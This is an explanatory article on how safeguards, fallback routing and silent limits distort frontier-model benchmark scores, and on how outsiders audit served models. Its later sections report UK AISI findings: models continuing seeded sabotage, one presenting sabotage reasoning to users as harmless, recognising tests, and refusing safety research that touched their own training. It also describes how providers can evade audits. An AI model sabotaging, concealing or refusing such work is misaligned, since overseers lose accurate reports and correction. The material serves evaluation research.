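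Excluding even a few tasks can affect a comparison between two models with close scores. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks, less than 3% of the total, that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those tasks count as zero, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks falls to about 90.3. If Fable 5 would have done them perfectly, its average rises to 93.1. Including the 26 tasks would also change Opus 4.8's average, so the results don't establish which model would score higher on the full set.

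A tester can check for this bias with a third model that answers everything. If that model scores about the same on the untouched tasks as on the whole test, the flagged tasks are probably not unusual in difficulty. On *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help and 24.0% of the full set, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The flagged tasks were therefore about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others. They might still have been harder or easier for Fable 5, whose strengths differ.

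Applying the formula to the same results reveals an inconsistency in the published figures. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The evaluators said it refused about 35% of tasks, which should give a combined rate of 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. The published combined rate was 22.0%, which would require a trigger rate of about 15%. The most likely explanation is that the 35% and the combined rate count different sets of tasks, but calculating limits for Fable 5 requires knowing which tasks each figure covers.

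### Long tasks suffer most

A question in an exam usually takes one call to the model. An agent, a model that works through a task by using tools, may make hundreds of calls, and each one gives a classifier another chance to act. If it acts on a share p of calls, independently, the chance that it touches a run of n calls is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 0.1% chance (p) of triggering a classifier, the classifier triggers at least once in 5% of runs of 50 calls, 39% of runs of 500 calls, and more than 99% of runs of 5,000 calls. A filter that hardly anyone notices in conversation can therefore interfere with a large share of the most demanding tests.

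A single flag can also affect every later call in a run. If the fallback model keeps the task until the end, a flag on the tenth of 500 calls means that it answers the remaining 490. Under the same assumptions, the fallback model would answer about 21% of all calls in the 500-call runs. The same filter on the same test could therefore be described as flagging 0.1% of calls, sending 21% of calls to the fallback model, or affecting 39% of runs.

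This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but they cluster, because some tasks involve a restricted subject throughout and others don't involve one at all. Suppose the classifier acts on 10% of calls in one run out of a hundred and on none in the other ninety-nine. The average is still 0.1% per call, but the filter affects only 1% of runs. The 39% figure applies when the flags are false alarms spread evenly over the test.

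In real runs, some refusals come immediately and others come partway through the task. On LatchBio's biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost at once, which fits a classifier reacting to the question. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In many of these cases, the model had just opened a data file. Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long-horizon tasks.

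The trigger rate also depends on the harness, the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its commands. On a benchmark called SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. The cause isn't clear, though harnesses can give a model different instructions and show it different amounts of the raw data. Testers therefore can't assume that a trigger rate from someone else's run of the same benchmark applies to their own.

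### What the programming interface returns

All these calculations need a count of how often the filter acted. Software that uses Anthropic's main programming interface can keep this count. When the filter blocks a request, the interface returns a structured category, which a program can read and tally before sending the request to another model. If the programmer has opted in to automatic fallback, the response records any fallback that occurred.

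In some of Anthropic's other products, users can't turn off the fallback, and the product emits a session event each time it happens. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Claude Code records this event in a log, separate from the text of the answer. Evaluators who score only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work without noticing. To separate the two models' work, they have to search the logs and match each event to a task.

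Testing with fallback on is usually more informative than letting the interface block requests. From one set of runs, the tester gets the untouched successes, the fallback successes and the trigger rate, and can calculate three of the four scores in the invented example. For an agent, it also helps to record which call was flagged first, because the earlier a run falls back, the less of the work Fable 5 did.

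### Fable 5 beside Mythos 5

Anthropic has access to both configurations, so it can compare the filtered and unfiltered scores directly. In the summary table of its system card, it does this for only four benchmarks and reports just one configuration for each of the rest. For cyber tests, it published scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off, but none for Fable 5.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
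|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Makes larger changes to real software | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a computer's screen | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Codes at the command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| CyberGym | Reproduces known security flaws | 83.8% | – | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147 | Writes working attacks on a browser engine | 88.4% | – | 8.8% |

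On the first three tests, Fable 5 scores within half a point of Mythos 5, so the classifiers can't have lowered its scores much. On Terminal-Bench, a safeguard stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5's score there was 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5's. If the filter caused the whole gap, then q(m − f) = 3.7 points with q = 0.209, so Mythos 5 would score about 18 points higher than the interrupted runs on the flagged trials.

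Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points on the whole test. If Opus 4.8 would do as well on the flagged trials from the start as it did when it took over halfway, then it trails by only about 2 points on the remaining trials, and most of Mythos 5's advantage lies in the fifth of the test that the classifiers flagged. This estimate is rough, because chance alone can move each score by a point or two. But it makes sense that a developer would restrict the subjects in which its new model has improved most, and in that case a fallback score would show almost none of the improvement.

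The cyber tests are the extreme case. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards taking over a browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Mythos 5 reached 10.75 of the 16 possible milestones on average, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Anthropic says the classifiers act consistently on all its cyber tests, so Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. That is probably close to true, although the safeguards on ExploitBench stepped in after an average of 27 turns, out of a permitted 300, and the stronger model had already done some of the work by then.

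When q is close to 1, the filter lowers the score by the difference between the two models' scores. That difference is about 6 points on CyberGym and about 80 on Firefox 147, even though the same classifiers trigger nearly every time on both. So a reader can't infer from a high trigger rate alone how much capability the filter hides. The score falls further if the system blocks requests instead of passing them on. When Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 in that mode, with no attempts to evade the safeguards, the model made no progress.

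Cyber comparisons between companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym and beat Fable 5. If the Fable 5 score came from runs with fallback, it should be near Opus 4.8's 78.1%, and the lead would be about 6 points. Against Anthropic's own figure for the unfiltered weights (Mythos 5), the lead is 0.7 points, which a difference in test conditions could easily produce. If blocked requests counted as failures, beating Fable 5 would not be evidence that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking.

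### What the leaderboards do

Independent evaluators have tested Fable 5 in different ways. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite index, tested it before release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model and published a single score that combined both models' answers. Fable 5 ranked first on the index at 64.9 and fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On GDPval-AA, which consists of office and professional work, it fell back on 2% of tasks.

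On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of the questions flagged and answered by Opus 4.8 instead. The unfiltered model's score could therefore be between 44% and 62%, or between 53% and 62% if it does at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the flagged questions. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 without tools, 59.0%, is within the narrower range, though the two organisations may have run the test differently.

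The ranking now labels such entries. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists Fable 5.1 with "Default Fallback" in its name. The label shows that the score belongs to a combination of models, but that combination can change. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1's default setting sent flagged requests to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. If a developer switches to a better fallback model, the blended score rises even though the main model is the same. In the invented example, a fallback model that solved 15 flagged tasks instead of 9 would raise the score from 58% to 64%.

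Fallback can account for a small lead on the index. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a later comparison in which Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. If about 8% of tasks still fell back to Opus 4.8 and the index behaved like a simple average, Fable 5 without fallback would have needed to score 12.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks to tie Opus 5. The result is still valid for a customer choosing between the two products, but it is weak evidence about which weights are more capable.

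Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with fallback, because the model often refused questions related to biology and hacking, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. This barely changed the score on its overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

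The drop of 37.6 points is qf, the share of questions that the classifier flagged and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the trigger rate must have been at least 37.6%. The score with fallback is within a point of the 94.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 is so good at these questions that substituting it for the stronger model barely lowers the score. The right figure is about 93% for a user who has turned fallback on and about 56% for one whose software stops at a block.

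ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5 because of a different safeguard. Anthropic keeps all prompts sent to the model for 30 days to help detect misuse, and the foundation would not let its private questions be stored. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation offered to test the model if it could do so without handing over the questions.

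A published score can also go out of date when the developer adjusts its classifiers. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it. Mercor, which makes the software benchmark APEX-SWE, reports in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the restored version solved 54.8% of the benchmark's tasks, about 10 points below its June score. Mercor attributes the drop to a new cyber classifier that sends more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Almost all of the drop came from tasks in which the model diagnoses faults from system records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional work outside software, the score fell only from 43.6% to 43.3%.

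This pattern fits Mercor's explanation, since diagnosing a fault can look like searching for a security hole. The size of the drop is harder to explain. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, about 20 points below Fable 5's score in June. If the newly flagged tasks were typical of the benchmark, the classifier would have had to divert about half of all the benchmark's tasks to lower the score by 10 points. It could have diverted fewer if Opus 4.8 was especially weak on the diverted tasks. Counting the fallbacks would show whether the classifier or some other change in the product caused the drop.

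Refusals can prevent an evaluator from getting a score at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the model. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. When refusals are that consistent, the trigger rate is close to 1, whether Opus 4.7 itself declined or a classifier stopped it, and the unfiltered score could be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%. The evaluation nevertheless put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The cyber part of that estimate must rest on something other than a completed run of the benchmark.

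## Can an outsider tell that a model has been weakened, and by what?

When users get a notice each time a filter acts, a tester can count the notices and put bounds on the unfiltered score. With a silent limit, like the first version of Fable 5's, the tester has to compare the model's answers with those of a reference model known to be at full strength. Most outsiders have no such reference. The obvious one for Fable 5 was Mythos 5, which few outsiders could use.

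### How large a comparison has to be

Suppose the tester does have a reference. It solves 70% of a certain kind of task, and the weakened model solves 60%. Chance moves both scores, so a handful of tasks won't show the difference reliably. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, the number of tasks that each model has to attempt is roughly:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

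The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power of the test, which is the chance of noticing a real difference, at 80%. To distinguish 70% from 60%, n must be about 350.

If the developer weakens the answers to only a tenth of the tasks, the average falls from 70% to 69%, and n rises to about 33,000. The gap is squared in the formula, so a gap ten times smaller requires roughly a hundred times as many tasks.

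An outsider will not find a limit as rare as Anthropic's silent one, which the company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, by sampling ordinary use. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of including an affected request. A sample of 10,000 would have had a 95% chance, but one mediocre answer among 10,000 would not prove that the model had been limited. If each affected request became 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, the overall success rate would fall by 0.003 percentage points. By the formula, detecting that drop would take more than three billion requests per model.

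The tester needs far fewer tasks if they come from the restricted subject. If every task triggers the limit, the tester again needs 350 per model. If only half of them do, the average drop is 5 points and the tester needs about 1,400.

But a targeted test requires the tester to know that the limit exists and roughly what it covers. Anthropic disclosed both for Fable 5. If a developer disclosed neither, testers would have to guess the subject. The tasks must also resemble the restricted work closely enough to trigger a classifier whose rule the tester doesn't know. They must be hard enough for the weakening to affect the results, but not too hard for the full model.

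A task of that kind, such as building part of a training pipeline, can take a skilled person days, and 350 of them would make a very large benchmark. With 38 tasks, the number METR used for its test of Mythos 5, a tester could reliably detect only drops of about 30 points or more. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed. If 15% of the tasks are solved only by the reference model and 5% only by the weakened model, about 155 shared tasks are enough to detect the 10-point difference.

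A tester without a clean copy can compare the product with its own past performance if the developer adds the limit later, but Fable 5 had its limit from the first day. The tester can also compare it with the developer's published scores, but those may come from another configuration or test set-up.

A tester can use an older or competing model as a baseline by comparing the two models on two kinds of work. Suppose Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 15 points on general programming but by only 5 points on training infrastructure. A silent limit on Fable 5 would explain the 10-point difference, but so would uneven ability, which is common. This comparison also combines four noisy scores instead of two, so it needs about 700 tasks for each score.

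### Audits of which model an interface serves

Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of auditing whether an interface serves the model that its operator claims. Many companies host language models developed by others, and a host can save money by quietly running a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one. Most of these audits compare the text of the answers instead of the share that are correct, so they can detect changes that hardly affect a benchmark score.

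Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a basic design. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the suspect interface and to a reference, such as a copy of the model that the auditor runs. The settings let the answers vary from one attempt to the next. The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both texts have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of these counts:

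> MMD = (similarity within the reference answers) + (similarity within the interface's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, as do two interface answers, but a reference answer and an interface answer agree at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could produce a value that large, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference and calculates the MMD between them. If fewer than 5% of those values are at least as large as the observed one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

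In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text). Gao and colleagues then audited nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 interfaces, 11 served something measurably different from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

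In another experiment, they trained a small Llama model further on programming data and tested it with prompts from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with programming. A developer who weakened a model on one subject by retraining all of its weights would therefore probably leave detectable traces on other subjects too.

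This doesn't help against a limit that a classifier switches on. If the developer loads the weakening add-on only for flagged requests, the model answers all other prompts exactly as the full-strength version would. On those prompts the audit reports a difference 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, however many answers the auditor collects. Including one prompt on the restricted subject among 25 helps only a little, because the MMD is an average over prompts and that prompt makes up only a twenty-fifth of it. The test in *Model Equality Testing* could detect such a limit if all the prompts were on the restricted subject, but the auditor would still need answers from the unweakened model to compare with.

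*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, applied the equality test to three resellers on four benchmarks. It found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. The paper similarly warns that passing the test does not prove that a reseller serves the official model faithfully, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected.

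### What a provider can do to evade an audit

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested audits against providers that try to avoid detection, for example by randomly mixing in answers from another model. When a compressed version of a Llama model wrote 20% of the answers, the equality test's power to detect the substitution fell to about 5%, no better than chance.

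A provider can also recognise the standard questions that auditors use, send those to the genuine model, and give everyone else the cheap one. With a silent limit on one subject, the developer instead recognises restricted requests and weakens only the answers to those. In both cases, an auditor who sends the wrong kind of prompt finds nothing wrong.

Simpler methods did worse. A program trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to distinguish compressed models from the originals, the programs were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores. On one broad knowledge test, the full Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%.

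Asking the model is no better. The models in the study could usually identify their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt could also make them identify themselves as a different model. This gives little reason to expect a model to detect, or accurately report, that a steering vector is weakening its answers.

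Log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens, carry much more information than the text. Even a slight change to the weights shifts them. But the auditor needs a copy of the weights and an interface that returns log probabilities to compare them. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. Different chips and software also shift them slightly, so the auditor has to allow for some mismatch.

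The most robust option that Cai and colleagues discuss is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their trial with a small model, this lowered total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, though users waited somewhat longer for the first token. To reveal a silent limit, the certificate would have to cover the classifier and any software that edits prompts, as well as the weights. The developer would have to agree to set this up and to let outsiders inspect the certified code.

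### Newer audits and their references

Recent methods are cheaper and better at detecting partial substitution. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In simulations, it detected substitution in 95% of cases when a reseller sent only 15% of requests to another model. This result is only loosely comparable with the equality test's failure at 20%, because Cai and colleagues substituted a compressed copy of the same model, which is much harder to notice than a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of rerouted requests from the returned text alone, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does so with fingerprints of each claimed model, in tests on 16 models from ten families.

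These methods are suited to catching a dishonest intermediary. *KBF*, for example, uses the developer's official interface as its standard. If the developer weakens the answers, the official interface itself needs checking, because a reseller that faithfully forwarded every request would return the weakened answers and still pass the audit.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) requires auditors to run a copy of the genuine model on their own computers, so it can't be used on models whose weights are secret. Its queries avoid recognisable patterns so that a provider can't easily give auditors special treatment. But an auditor looking for a limit on help with AI development needs recognisable queries, because they must look like the restricted work.

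Other researchers compare an interface with its own past behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, each needing only one token of output, on 189 interfaces for more than four months. It reports 37 suspected changes on 29 interfaces. When the researchers asked two of the providers about the changes, both declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. These checks can show that something changed, but the change could be a harmless software update.

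*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without log probabilities. The method searches for short prompts to which the model gives two next tokens almost equal probability, because even a slight change in the model then noticeably alters how often each token appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method, and the researchers ran it on 131 interfaces. In principle, an auditor could find such prompts within a restricted subject and monitor them for years at little cost. This might reveal a limit that a developer silently added after the monitoring began, if such short prompts triggered the classifier.

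| Audit | Reference | Would it catch a developer's silent limit on one subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Published weights or earlier answers | Only with prompts on that subject and unweakened answers to compare |
| Zhu and colleagues | A local copy of the model | No, if the weights are secret |
| *KBF* | The developer's official interface | No, because the reference has the same limit |
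| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | The interface's own past | Only if the limit began after the monitoring did and the prompts trigger it |
| Certified hardware, as Cai and colleagues propose | Certified software and weights | Yes, if the certificate covers everything between request and answer |

Without access to an unweakened version, none of the methods based on text alone would have been enough for a closed model that was silently limited from its first day, such as Fable 5.

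### Separating a filter from a refusal

A tester who knows that something is holding a model back still has to find out what it is. This is easiest when the answer never arrives. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families. A program posing as a user held five-round conversations with each model in 298 scenarios about chemistry and biology, pressing harder for dangerous information in each round. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well the tested system resisted, from 0 to 100.

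The share of turns with an empty reply ranged from 0% for three older models to 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across the 12 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the defence score, partly because the scoring gives empty replies nearly full marks. A system can also score well by refusing in words, as Kimi K3 did, with a defence score of 95.8 and only 2.3% of its turns empty.

Jin and colleagues gave each model 200 single questions and used simple rules to separate empty replies from refusals. A reply without text counts as empty. A reply counts as a refusal if one of a fixed list of refusal phrases appears in its first 500 characters. All other replies count as compliance.

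By this method, Opus 4.8 withheld an answer to 18% of the questions. It refused in words on 1% and gave an empty response on 17%. GPT-5.5 withheld an answer to 12% of the questions, including 9% on which it refused in words. Opus 4.8 therefore looks more reluctant by the total, but GPT-5.5 refused in words nine times as often.

The distinction also affects estimates of risk. Jin and colleagues multiply the share of questions a system answers by how harmful the answers are on a 100-point scale. Opus 4.8 scores 63.9 and GPT-5.5 scores 64.1 when empty replies are counted as harmless. The scores rise to 77.2 and 66.3 if the empty replies are assumed to be as harmful as each model's other answers. The first pair of scores describes the deployed systems, and the second is a guess at how the models would score without the filter but with their own refusals still in place.

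For the five-round conversations, the researchers also calculated the defence score using only scenarios in which every turn got a visible reply. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 89.9 to 69.4, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance came from something other than the model. Opus 4.8 still scored 98.5, but only 57 of the 298 scenarios remained, and a filter tends to let through the milder ones. Counting every scenario with only empty replies as zero gives Opus 4.8 a score of 23.7. The model's own resistance in the missing scenarios could be anywhere between those two scores.

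Jin and colleagues infer a filter because the empty replies came without an error message. That is probably right for the Claude models, given Anthropic's chemistry and biology classifiers. The three Opus models returned empty replies at high rates, while the older Claude 3 Haiku did so only 0.7% of the time. But an empty reply can also come from a technical fault. It also doesn't show that the provider gave no reason, because a testing program that saved only the text would lose a reason that the interface reported separately.

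The scores are better for ranking the systems' defences than for measuring their strength, because the judge model rated them 23.8 points higher on average than three human experts did. The method also can't detect silent degradation of the kind Anthropic first built into Fable 5. A weakened answer contains text and no refusal phrase, so the rules would count it as compliance, and the judge model would only have somewhat less useful content to score.

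### When the model itself might hold back

A model may also weaken its own answers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested for this in AI safety research, where a model might have a stake in the outcome. If a model quietly did poor work on a study meant to make its successors easier to control, the researchers could draw the wrong conclusion.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's earlier tests, which placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. The assistant had to do work such as producing training data or summarising experiments on another model, and each scenario gave it chances to do the work badly on purpose. The grading model had a description of good and poor work to use as a reference, which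 outsiders usually lack.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The grading model flagged some runs, but people reviewed a sample of those and judged every one a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or that contributed directly to their own training or deployment.

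The design helps identify what causes refusals because the researchers could change one feature of the scenario at a time. They could keep the research method but change the purpose, for example from reducing a model's instinct for self-preservation to improving its mathematics. They could also change whether the work would alter the tested model or a different one. They concluded from these comparisons that the purpose of the research generally drove the refusals.

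The comparisons were imperfect. In one case, the simulating model turned a task about better mathematics into one about doing pupils' homework for them, which the tested models sometimes refused for a different reason. The researchers removed the instruction encouraging the simulating model to look for problems and ran further scenarios. The simulating model could also go back after a refusal and try another approach, so the refusal rate depends on whether it includes refusals at any point or only those in the final version of the conversation.

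A later study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer models in 297 scenarios. Again no model sabotaged the work unprompted, and Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, almost never refused to do it. If the scenarios were independent random samples of the situations that matter, finding no sabotage in 297 of them would rule out a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. The actual evidence is weaker, because the scenarios share a design and a careful saboteur might fool the graders.

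UK AISI also tested how models behave once sabotage has begun. Another model wrote the first part of a job, including an attempt at sabotage, and the tested model had to continue as if it had done that work itself.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

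These rates are weaker evidence of what models do on their own, because the researchers supplied the bad start. Another result matters more for attribution. When the earlier work included explicit reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as harmless in 65% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was between 5% and 8%. The institute doesn't know the cause. A tester who saw only the final output would have missed the evidence in that reasoning.

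A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would produce the same clean results as one that never sabotages, and this weakness in the tests is hard to remove. All four newer models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to. In the earlier study, when reasoning before answering, Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in 36.3% of scenarios, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

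Anthropic lists refusal to assist with AI safety research as a separate evaluation in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The source of a refusal in such a test is easier to identify if the model tested is Mythos 5 with its external safeguards off.

### Narrowing down the cause from outside

An outsider can still rule out some explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, a tester could take a problem from distributed training, such as dividing a calculation among many chips so that none of them waits for the others, and rewrite it as a problem about weather simulation. If the model solves the rewritten version much more often, lack of skill probably doesn't explain its failures on the original. The rewritten version might also be easier, so the tester should give both versions to a model without the restriction, such as Opus 5.

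This comparison wouldn't distinguish a silent limit from sabotage, since either could depend on the subject. Keeping the technical task the same and changing only its stated consequence for the model might. A classifier that looks for training infrastructure would probably react the same way to both versions, while a model protecting itself would do worse on the version that threatens it. But this test would miss a model that sabotages for another reason, and the classifier might still react to the changed wording.

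For a firm answer, the developer has to switch off one safeguard at a time and see whether the score recovers.

| Explanation | What an outsider sees | Observation that separates it from the others | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | A poor answer | The answer stays poor with the safeguards off, strong elicitation and a little further training | The developer, or a tester with the same access |
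| Refusal by the model | A reply that declines in words | The refusal remains with the external filters off and disappears in a helpful-only version | Outsiders can see the refusal; the developer can confirm its source |
| Visible filter | An error, a notice, a reported category or another model's answer | The interface records a block or fallback | Any outsider who saves the full response |
| Silent filter that drops answers | An empty reply | Empty replies recur on one subject and stop when the developer switches the filter off | Outsiders can see the pattern; the developer can confirm the cause |
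| Silent degradation | A weaker answer, with no notice | The same weights do better on the same task when the developer switches the intervention off | The developer, or a tester with access to both versions |
| Sabotage by the model | A weaker answer that looks sincere | The weakness remains with all external safeguards off, varies with what is at stake for the model, and matches signs of intent in its reasoning or internal activity | A tester with access to the unrestricted model and its reasoning |

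## What does testing the model without its safeguards show?

A developer can answer many questions that an outsider cannot by running the same tasks on the product and on the model with its safeguards removed. The run without safeguards estimates how much harm the model could do if they failed, for example because someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak. The run with safeguards estimates how much harm people could do with the product as deployed.

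The difference between estimates of what the model can do with and without its safeguards is meant to show how much protection the safeguards give. Like any test score, both estimates are lower bounds, so the difference can be too high or too low. If testers make only a weak attempt to get past the safeguards, the safeguards look better than they are.

### Switching off filters and removing refusals

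"Without safeguards" can mean that the developer has switched off the classifiers around the model, or that it has also produced a helpful-only version, which has different weights. Anthropic sent Mythos 5 harmful requests in seven languages with no external safeguards running, and 97.09% of its replies gave no help with the harm. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, scored 96.94%, which is the same within the margin of error. For these kinds of misuse, nearly all the protection comes from the weights, so testers learn almost nothing about what the model could do if it agreed to help by only switching off the filters.

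By contrast, Fable 5's classifiers stop nearly every attempt at the cyber tests, so testing the model without its safeguards reveals most of the hacking ability they hide.

Let D be the score of the deployed product, M the score of the same weights with the filters off, and H the score of the helpful-only version. Then:

> H − D = (H − M) + (M − D)

Suppose the product solves 10 of 100 tasks, the released weights solve 30 with the filters off, and the helpful-only version solves 65. The filters account for 20 points, because nothing else changed between those two runs. The other 35 points reflect both refusals and any other differences between the two sets of weights. If the helpful-only version comes from an earlier stage of training and would solve 5 fewer tasks than the final model if neither refused, then refusals lowered the final model's score by about 40 points.

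### The case for reporting both results

The argument for publishing both halves comes from researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that either result can mislead by itself. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe until someone gets past the refusals. A model too weak to be dangerous looks safe too, but its developer learns nothing about whether the same safeguards would hold for a stronger successor. They work through four combinations:

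| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Behaviour with safeguards | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer as a product, and even to publish the weights |
| No | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but stronger models will need better safeguards |
| Yes | Refuses reliably | Possibly safe behind a controlled interface, if the weights stay secure |
| Yes | Often complies | Not ready for any kind of release |

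As outsiders, Bowen and colleagues had no unrestricted versions of the models to test. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but mild enough that models rarely refuse them. They then had a model rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so they would have looked equally risky on a knowledge test alone. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on the questions. With only 39 requests, GPT-4o's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, but that is small enough to distinguish it from the other models. Choosing thresholds for decisions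 based on such figures is harder, and in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call their own cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary.

A survey of what developers published found detailed results both with and without safeguards only from OpenAI, for o1. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Anthropic reported results for Claude 3 and 3.5 only from a "low-refusal" version, without specifying how often it refused. Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. It also described some cyber tests as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing, which again confuses filters with refusals. Alibaba published a cursory evaluation, and DeepSeek published none for its V3 and R1 models. Outside testers, including METR and UK AISI, worked mostly with the safeguarded versions.

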